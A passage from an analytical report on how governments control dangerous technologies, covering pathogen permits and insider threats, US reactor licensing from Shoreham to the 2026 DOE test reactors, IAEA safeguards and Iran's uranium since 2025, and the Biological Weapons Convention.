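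Both kinds of suspension are quick once officials decide on them. CDC stopped the *Brucella* work two days after its inspection, and NIH began suspending projects the month after the president's order. At Texas A&M, the first order came fourteen months after the infection, and most of that time passed before officials learned of the infection from a watchdog group. A funding agency has some advantage in finding out about experiments, because applicants have to describe them to get the money, although they may describe them badly.

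The programme also had too few inspectors. GAO found that between 2004 and 2008 the number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level in CDC's part of the programme rose from 415 to 1,362, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28.

### Insiders and anthrax

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, was solely responsible. Ivins had died of a drug overdose the month before, so the case never went to trial.

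The letters came before the present rules, but those rules might not have stopped Ivins. He had a legitimate reason to work with anthrax, and during the investigation he kept his security clearance and passed a lie detector test. The FBI's check on laboratory workers looks for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country, so it cannot reveal what a scientist with a clean record intends to do.

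Counting the material cannot reliably reveal a theft. A flask in Ivins's care originally held about 30 trillion spores, and experts told GAO that ordinary counting error could hide the loss of up to 5% of them. Bacteria also multiply, so a theft too small to detect could still matter. Inspectors can account for uranium more easily because it does not grow.

The evidence for stricter screening is poor. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity found little sign that screening programmes can identify dangerous insiders, and some scientists told GAO that intrusive ones damage morale. If Ivins was guilty, he was one person in about 60 years among several thousand with the same opportunity.

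Reducing the number of people with access would be a more reliable precaution. The government at first increased it by paying for a large expansion of biodefence research after the attacks. The number of people with CDC approval grew from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008, although by 2024 the total for both agencies was below 9,000.

### Organisms outside the list

A list makes the law clear, but regulators have to know about an organism before they can add it. In 2009 GAO cited the original SARS virus as an example of a dangerous pathogen that was not a select agent, though it has since been added. The agencies have also listed certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID viruses by description, so a list can cover new organisms that officials have foreseen. The list did not cover the hybrid that Boston University made in 2022 from two strains of the COVID virus, because neither strain was a listed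 agent.

DNA synthesis weakens control by custody even for organisms that are on the list.

Many listed agents also occur in nature. Laboratories reported identifying listed agents 1,484 times in 2024 through diagnosis and similar testing, including 12 cases of plague bacteria. An unregistered laboratory that finds one must notify the programme and then either register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. This rule extends control to samples found outside registered laboratories, but it cannot make the organism as scarce as a material that exists only in guarded buildings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in a 2009 report quoted by GAO that the government could make it harder for a determined adversary to obtain dangerous pathogens but could not prevent it.

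The permit system does not cover laboratories that work only with unlisted pathogens, such as West Nile virus, or the equipment they use. When GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies in 2007, none knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Britain, by contrast, required new high-containment laboratories to get consent or a licence before starting work with animal pathogens or genetically modified human pathogens. More recently, federal agencies sold export-controlled surplus laboratory equipment to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* (2026).

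### Smallpox

Controlling possession works best for smallpox, because the virus no longer circulates in nature. The World Health Organization (WHO) authorises only two places to hold it: CDC's laboratories in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

These two laboratories need outside approval for their research on the live virus. A WHO committee with members from every region of the world votes each year on all such work, according to *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of CDC's poxvirus branch. A scientific subcommittee reviews the individual proposals. In its report on the committee's 2014 meeting, WHO noted that all the live-virus proposals the subcommittee had approved for 2013–14 were extensions of existing work.

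WHO also inspects both sites every two years. Its team visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to deal with less urgent issues. WHO cannot force the American or Russian government to comply, so it depends on their cooperation.

The arrangement was meant to be temporary. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* dates the committee to 1999, when it began helping to carry out a resolution on destroying the remaining stocks. In 2024 WHO's member states endorsed keeping the stocks for further research, and they plan to review the question by 2029. Supporters say keeping the virus helps scientists prepare for smallpox and treat mpox, a related disease.

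Even this system missed some of the smallpox virus. Vials found on the NIH campus in 2014 appeared to date from the 1950s, and two contained live virus. They had been outside both authorised repositories the whole time WHO supervised the official stocks. Accidents that summer led CDC to stop transferring certain hazardous materials between laboratories. Grens, in *CDC Lab Resumes After Safety Lapses*, reported that a tuberculosis laboratory was allowed to resume in late July after it passed a safety inspection.

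## Reactor licensing and permission to build

A pathogen permit covers an organism that already exists, but US nuclear law requires a company to get permission before it builds a power reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can therefore stop a project years before it produces electricity.

### Why permission comes before construction

The rule grew out of military secrecy. A 1946 law made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the industry, but it forbids anyone in the country to make, acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence. The ban in drug law, by contrast, applies only when a company ships an unapproved drug.

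Unlike most drugs, a reactor can harm the public before its owner sells any electricity. A large reactor that has run at high power contains enough radioactive material to contaminate a region, and its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The first full-power test therefore exposes people nearby to the same kind of accident as commercial operation.

A reactor without fuel cannot irradiate anyone, so the danger of radiation explains why a company needs permission to load the fuel, but not why it needs permission to build. The construction permit deals with mistakes that are hard to correct later. Nobody can move a finished plant away from a city, and strengthening a building after the concrete has set can cost more than building it strong enough at the start.

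### The two-step licence

The NRC's older licensing route, Part 50 of its regulations, dates from 1956. A company first submits a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the site, the main features of the design and the accidents the reactor must withstand. NRC staff and a separate committee of reactor safety experts review the analysis, and the agency studies the environmental effects and holds a hearing. If the agency is satisfied, it issues a construction permit.

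The company finishes the detailed design while it builds the reactor. It then submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, and opponents can ask for another hearing. The NRC often allows testing at up to 5% of full power before it decides on full operation.

Under this procedure a company could start building before regulators had decided whether the plant would be safe to run. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed this for Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit, reasoning that the full safety finding could wait for the operating licence because the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the applicant, and that no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used.

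Research reactors follow the same two steps. The Atomic Energy Act limits the NRC's regulation of them to what safety and security require, so the analysis is usually simpler for a small university reactor. Utah San Rafael Energy Lab's *Nuclear Energy FAQs from Rural Utah*, written for people living near a planned test reactor, said the standards were no less rigorous than those for larger reactors. The standards are meant to give the public the same protection, but a reactor with little fuel and little heat can meet them with much less equipment. Owners of both small and large reactors must apply before they build.

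### The pause after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. The NRC stopped issuing new licences while it worked out what the accident meant for other plants. It could do this without a new law because utilities already needed its permission to load fuel into a finished reactor.

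The agency resumed issuing low-power licences in February 1980, with Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee. In August it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to North Anna 2 in Virginia, nearly 17 months after the core melted. By then applicants had to meet new requirements for operator training, control-room instruments and emergency planning. The agency licensed more than forty other reactors for full power over the next nine years.

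During the halt, utilities that already had construction permits kept building, and most operating reactors kept running. But the NRC required several reactors similar to the damaged one to close that spring for changes. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been shut for refuelling, did not restart until October 1985.

A utility had little chance of breaking the halt secretly. The country had a few dozen unfinished plants, all on sites that the NRC had approved and inspected. To start one, a utility would have had to load many tonnes of licensed uranium fuel in front of hundreds of workers, then sell the electricity at rates set by state officials. In many countries, international inspectors also check the fuel. The halt was costly for utilities that were paying interest on finished plants, but none could escape it by changing funders or moving the plant to another state.

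### Shoreham

The accident also changed what a plant needed for a full-power licence. In 1980 the NRC began to require emergency plans covering roughly ten miles around each reactor. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was then well into building a plant at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island. People could leave the island by road only by driving west towards New York City.

LILCO had ordered the reactor in February 1967, according to *Best of the Nuclear Power Boondoggles*, by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service. LILCO received its construction permit in 1973. In 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15–1 that the county could not be safely evacuated, Newsday reports, and the county and state refused to take part in an emergency plan. LILCO still finished the plant in 1984.

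The Shoreham nuclear plant was originally estimated to cost $65 million and ended up costing nearly $5.5 billion, according to the Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham nuclear plant construction completed*. General inflation would have raised the estimate to only about $200 million by 1984. LILCO, the plant's owner, had enlarged it along the way, and the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* describes vibration problems in the emergency diesel generators that also affected other plants.

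The NRC let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5% of full power from 1985. The tests were equivalent to only about two days at full power, but they made the equipment radioactive, so someone would have to decontaminate the plant even if it never sold any electricity.

In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own emergency plan if local governments refused to help. Under the new rule it issued Shoreham's full operating licence in April 1989. Six weeks earlier, LILCO had agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for a dollar (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). LILCO shut the plant permanently on 28 June, and it never operated commercially. The agreement left LILCO's customers to pay most of the cost, which Newsday put at $6 billion by 1994.

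The decisive refusal came from the state, not the federal regulator. Neither the state nor the county could veto a federal licence, but the state controlled LILCO's electricity rates, and LILCO needed higher rates to survive. Massachusetts likewise refused to take part in emergency planning for the Seabrook plant in neighbouring New Hampshire, but the NRC licensed the plant in 1990 under the same new rule. No state took Seabrook over, and it is still running.

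### The effect of money already spent

Money already spent can change a decision even if nobody is biased. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion to build and will produce benefits worth $4 billion, after subtracting running costs and an allowance for accidents. Nobody should build it. But once it is finished, running it gains $4 billion and scrapping it gains nothing, because the $5 billion is spent either way. An official should therefore refuse permission to build the plant but, with the same information, let it run if it has already been built.

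By law, the NRC may not accept inadequate safety to spare an owner a loss, but its officials still have to judge what is adequate. The 1987 rule is at least consistent with Douglas's worry, because the agency relaxed its emergency planning requirement when two finished plants could not meet it as written. Defenders of the change reasonably answered that any county could otherwise block a federal licence by declining to plan, and that local officials would certainly help in a real emergency.

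Late refusals are therefore less likely and more expensive. Shoreham's opponents succeeded, but they could not recover the money spent on the plant, and most of the people who paid for it had no part in deciding to build it.

### One licence before construction

In 1989, the year Shoreham closed, the NRC created a second licensing route, Part 52, intended to settle disputes before construction. A company can get early approval for a site, and a manufacturer can have a standard design certified for use at many sites. A combined licence then authorises construction and, subject to conditions, operation.

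The application must contain an essentially complete design and an emergency plan. The licence lists the tests and inspections that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. At that stage, opponents can get a further hearing only on whether the plant meets the licence's criteria for those tests and inspections, so they cannot reopen the choice of site.

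A combined licence would have helped LILCO only partly. It would have settled the emergency plan before construction, but Shoreham got its permit six years before Three Mile Island, when few people were thinking about evacuation. An early decision protects the investor from objections that someone could have raised sooner. If a danger becomes apparent only later, the finality of that decision puts people living nearby at a disadvantage, although the NRC can still order changes needed for adequate protection.

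The combined licence also did not prevent large losses. The first went to two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in February 2012. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the early estimate. Two reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina received theirs in March 2012. Their owners abandoned them in 2017, after spending about $9 billion, because costs had risen and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt.

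Part 53, the third route, took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It mainly changes the technical standards. Part 50 was written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types have had to ask for exemptions. Under Part 53 they can instead use a risk analysis to show that their design meets general safety goals. Developers can also complete licensing in stages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment* (2026), but they still need permission before they build.

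The agency has also proposed separate rules for very small reactors. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### Test reactors without an NRC licence

A developer can also build a reactor without applying to the NRC. The Department of Energy (DOE) has long regulated its own reactors, which it used for research and weapons work, mostly on government land. In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to approve at least three privately developed test reactors, with the goal that each reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026.

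The DOE chose 11 projects from ten companies that August but offered no funding. The companies wanted faster approval, and the NRC was only consulting on the programme, according to NPR (2025). The Utah lab had told residents that a test reactor planned by Valar Atomics would go through Part 50, but the company took the DOE route for its reactor, Ward 250.

Five reactors had reached criticality by 6 August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026):

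| Company | Reactor | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Mark-0 | 4 June 2026 |
| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | June 2026 |
| Deployable Energy | Unity | 1 July 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics | Critical Test Reactor | 4 July 2026 |
| Oklo | Groves | Announced by 6 August 2026 |

The programme met its deadline, though many experts had doubted that it could. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the DOE's nuclear energy office, had said that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts.

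Mark-0 reached criticality in a "zero-power" test, in which the chain reaction produces almost no heat. Such a test checks the physics of the core but provides little evidence about cooling it at full power or about how the fuel behaves over several years. It therefore proves less than the Department of Energy (2026) suggested when it said the test confirmed that the reactor could operate safely. Antares's representative made a more modest claim, calling criticality "a stepping stone" to a prototype that would produce electricity, in the American Nuclear Society's *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026).

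### Credit for a DOE approval

A company that wants to sell power from one of these designs still needs an NRC licence. On 22 October 2026 the agency finalised a rule on how much the earlier approval counts towards that licence. It had proposed the rule in April and received 136 distinct comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

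An applicant may now cite an authorisation from the DOE or the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) as evidence that a design performs its safety functions. The applicant must show how that evidence satisfies the NRC's own requirements and address any differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one, such as a change of design or a site with different hazards. Optional guidance issued on 23 November maps some of the NRC's basic requirements for these applicants, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

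The NRC formally keeps the final decision. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* acknowledges that the president's order behind the rule says the agency should consider only new risks, not those the DOE has already addressed. A reviewer who doubts the DOE's analysis of an old risk will have to choose between that instruction and the requirement that the applicant prove compliance. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that related orders also told the NRC to finish reviewing new designs within 18 months. That deadline leaves less time to repeat the DOE's work.

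### Staged testing or a way round the regulator

Supporters make a good engineering argument that measurements from a small reactor can replace assumptions in a safety analysis. A company that must license a full commercial plant before testing anything has to rely heavily on calculation. In the early decades of nuclear power, the government built dozens of experimental reactors in Idaho, and the industry learned a great deal from them.

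The DOE also has its own approval points. A company first agrees with the department on its safety requirements and methods, then submits preliminary and final safety analyses, much as it would under Part 50. Brett Rampal, of the consultancy Veriten, told ProPublica that the NRC had been "frozen in time" and that this was a good moment to work quickly.

Critics object mostly to how the department used its freedom. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the orders that govern these reactors, leaving about a third of the original length. Officials shared the new versions with the companies but not the public, which was lawful because internal orders do not require public comment. The department published them only after NPR requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (NPR, 2026).

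Seven security directives totalling over 500 pages became one order of 23 pages. A shorter rule is not necessarily weaker, but some of these changes did reduce protection. The orders no longer require operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Discharges of radioactive material into sewers were "prohibited" and now "should be avoided". The department said that it had removed only unnecessary burdens and that safety had not suffered. Even Huff, who thinks the rule on low doses deserves reconsideration, called the environmental changes a clear loosening that the public should have had a chance to discuss.

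The DOE's dual role is a more basic problem. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up, largely because of that conflict of interest, and gave the licensing of commercial reactors to the NRC. In the pilot programme, the DOE was under orders to produce three working reactors by a holiday deadline while also judging whether they were safe. Each company had a "Concierge Team" that worked to speed its application and reported to the energy secretary. The department says the team had no authority over the safety reviewers. The NRC may also be less independent than it was, since the administration is pressing it to approve reactors faster with fewer staff, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*.

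The legal boundary is also uncertain. Under the 1974 law that created the NRC, a new DOE demonstration reactor needs an NRC licence if its purpose is to show that the design is suitable for commercial use. The executive order uses the term "test" reactors, which would fall outside that requirement, while the NRC's new rule uses "demonstration" reactors. The companies involved clearly hope for commercial sales afterwards.

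A brief zero-power experiment at a national laboratory is easy to defend as staged testing, because little can go wrong and the company learns something before it commits to a larger plant. Deep Fission's project in Kansas is harder to defend this way. The company plans to put a pressurised-water reactor in a borehole a mile deep, test it under the DOE's authority, and then have the NRC license the same reactor for commercial operation. The NRC would be deciding about a plant its owner had already paid for and built, which is the situation the combined licence was supposed to prevent.

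### Whether licensing stifled nuclear power

Many people in the industry blame the NRC for how few reactors the United States has built since the 1970s, and some evidence supports them. The NRC changed its requirements while plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Part 50 made this worse by letting builders start with incomplete designs. Long reviews also delayed the first sale of electricity while interest accumulated.

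US utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the rules that followed it. They ordered about 40 in 1973, four in 1975 and none after 1978. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis but grew much more slowly afterwards, so utilities had more plants on order than they needed. Stricter reactor rules in the early 1970s may have contributed, but they cannot explain why utilities also cancelled many coal plants.

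Interest rates rose sharply at about the same time, and their effect is hard to separate from that of delay. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. The total it owes when the plant opens depends on both the rate and the time:

| Construction time | At 7% interest | At 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.19 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.49 billion | $2.01 billion |

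Doubling the construction time adds $300 million at the lower interest rate and $660 million at the higher one. A regulatory delay therefore adds far more to the cost when interest rates are high, and it would be misleading to attribute the whole increase to either the delay or the rate.

Studies of construction costs also find that regulation is only partly to blame. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that "soft" costs such as supervising labour accounted for more than half of the rise in US costs between 1976 and 1987. Later plants of a standard design tended to cost more than the first one, although experience should have made them cheaper. Safety rules can increase the need for supervision, so regulation may account for some of these soft costs. But the study also found that workers at recent plants were far less productive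 than the industry had expected.

The combined licences offer the most direct test of whether licensing held back construction. By 2018 the NRC had issued them for 14 reactors, but utilities had completed only the two at Vogtle by late 2026. Most of the others never got beyond planning, although their owners had permission to build. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says that low natural gas prices since about 2010 dampened plans for new reactors. However, these were all large plants, and a review cost little compared with construction. If a review cost as much for a reactor a hundredth of the size, the expense could decide whether anyone tried to build it.

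## Treaties that forbid weapons development

A reactor licence protects people nearby from accidents, but it cannot assure other countries that the owner's government will keep the fuel out of a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most member states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing germ weapons, but it has no inspectors.

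The countries with the most experience of building nuclear weapons face the lightest checks. Among NPT members, only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, because they had tested them before 1967. They choose which civilian facilities to open for inspection and can withdraw material from inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and accept inspection only of specified items. The IAEA's findings for both groups, given in NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, cover only the facilities and items under inspection.

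### Counting nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, neither of which can be mined. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, so a country has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. To get plutonium, it has to run a reactor and then chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both routes need specialised plants, and instruments can identify and measure the product by its radiation.

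Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion of this material to weapons. The government first declares its facilities, their designs and the material in them. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples. They also check that the plant matches its declared design. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. Cameras record movements between visits.

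The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's 2001 glossary pairs these amounts with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal weapon parts | Detection goal |
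|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

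The conversion times apply to a country that has already built and tested everything else it needs. Such a country could turn stolen metal into weapon parts before a monthly inspection found it missing. Few governments would be so well prepared, and they would still have to assemble the weapon, but there would be little time to spare. Inspectors have no power to seize anything, so the system works by making a government expect that others will find out in time to react.

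### A material balance

To check a plant that handles loose material, such as powders and liquids, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 120 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 127 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 120 + 800 − 790 − 127 = 3 kg.

If a plant's measured plutonium is 3 kg less than its records show, the missing material may never have left the building. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and every measurement has some error. Suppose the combined errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of at most 5%, which here puts the alarm threshold at about 3.3 kg, so a 3 kg shortfall would not trigger it. If someone had removed 8 kg, the shortfall would trigger the alarm about 99% of the time.

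At a plant ten times larger with the same percentage errors, the standard deviation would be 20 kg and the alarm threshold 33 kg. The same theft of 8 kg would raise the alarm only about 11% of the time. Better measurement and more frequent balances help, but inspectors at a large plant also have to rely on seals and cameras.

A government can also try to deceive inspectors. It might replace fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another site during an inspection, or remove so little at a time that each loss falls within the measurement error. The agency's planners assume that anyone diverting material will try something like this.

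### Iraq's undeclared plants

These measures check what a government has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding a diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council made much wider inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Within months, inspectors uncovered a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people.

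Iraq had pursued several enrichment methods at once. One used large electromagnetic separators, as the American bomb project had in the 1940s. Foreign experts had thought this method too inefficient for anyone to bother with. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when an inspection team photographed trucks carrying the separators away. In September another team found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi guards held its members in a Baghdad car park for four days.

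After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, which the war interrupted. But the main programme had not depended on diverting declared material, so even perfect accounting at the declared buildings would have missed it.

The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. A government that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and must let inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can take swabs there to look for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves, which are hard to clean away.

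The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there. Otherwise, it can draw that conclusion only about the material it knows about. It does not offer absolute assurance in either case.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. That month, inspectors lost access to its workshops for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where they saw Iran enrich uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Safeguards do not cap enrichment, so the inspectors could report this but had no authority to stop it.

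On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-country Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States joined the attacks. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

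According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. In February 2026 ThePrint reported that the agency and Western powers believed most of it was intact, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check.

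| | What inspectors knew by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspected on 12–15 September 2026 |
| Undamaged facilities in Tehran | Almost all visited by November 2025, none from March 2026 on |
| Seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | No access since the attacks |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan, declared on 12 June 2025 | Never inspected, exact location unknown |
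| Uranium enriched up to 60% | Present amount and whereabouts unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 |

The Isfahan enrichment plant shows that declaring a site is of little use unless inspectors can visit it. Inspectors were due there on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026 they showed vehicles at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium of this kind, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but by then it had gone unchecked for about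 17 months.

Several attempts to restore inspections have failed. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then agreed new procedures with the agency in Cairo in September. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, from an Iranian news agency, describes the visits in Tehran that followed. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, but Iran said the visits would have to wait for a final deal, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

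Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections. Its ambassador to the agency argued that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Iran also fears leaks, with some reason, since an accurate report of the uranium's location would help anyone planning another strike. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents them (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

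The bombing made inspection harder, and Iran had been admitting inspectors to the main plants until the bombing began. But it does not explain the restrictions of 2021, or why inspectors cannot visit undamaged buildings in Tehran that they visited in autumn 2025. The strikes stopped work at the known enrichment plants more abruptly than any inspector could have, but they also ended regular measurement of the material that most worried the attackers.

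Enforcement has been slow. The agency's statute required the Board to report its finding of June 2025 to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the other three Western powers, says the Board repeatedly put this off to give Iran time. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. That was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Action by the Council is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any penalty. The Council's resolutions already order Iran to halt all enrichment, and the IAEA cannot tell whether Iran has obeyed.

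Iran could also leave the treaty with only three months' notice and a statement of reasons. Its parliament debated leaving in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

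### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention covers more activities than the NPT and makes no exception for the great powers. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention does not list research among the forbidden acts.

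A member that suspects another of violating the convention can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. The convention has a small support office in Geneva, which does not carry out inspections. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many do not.

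The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of the three governments that took charge of its founding documents. At about the time it joined, it greatly expanded a secret programme to develop the weapons the convention banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce, including military laboratories, reach about 60,000. These estimates are rough because they rest largely on the accounts of former insiders, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme was the largest of its kind in history.

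In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not send anyone to investigate. When Soviet doctors presented the contaminated meat explanation to American audiences in 1988, some respected scientists found it plausible.

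People with direct knowledge revealed the truth. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the spores. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American officials pressed Moscow in private and visited four of the sites in January 1991, where their hosts obstructed them. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States that year and supplied much more detail.

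The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The team traced where the victims had been in the first days of April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound, and animals had died further along the same line. The line matched the wind direction on 2 April. This was strong evidence of an airborne leak, but the team published it 15 years after the outbreak.

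Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits petered out within a few years, and outsiders never got into Russia's main military laboratories. The American government still maintains that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Why biology is harder to inspect

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence work.

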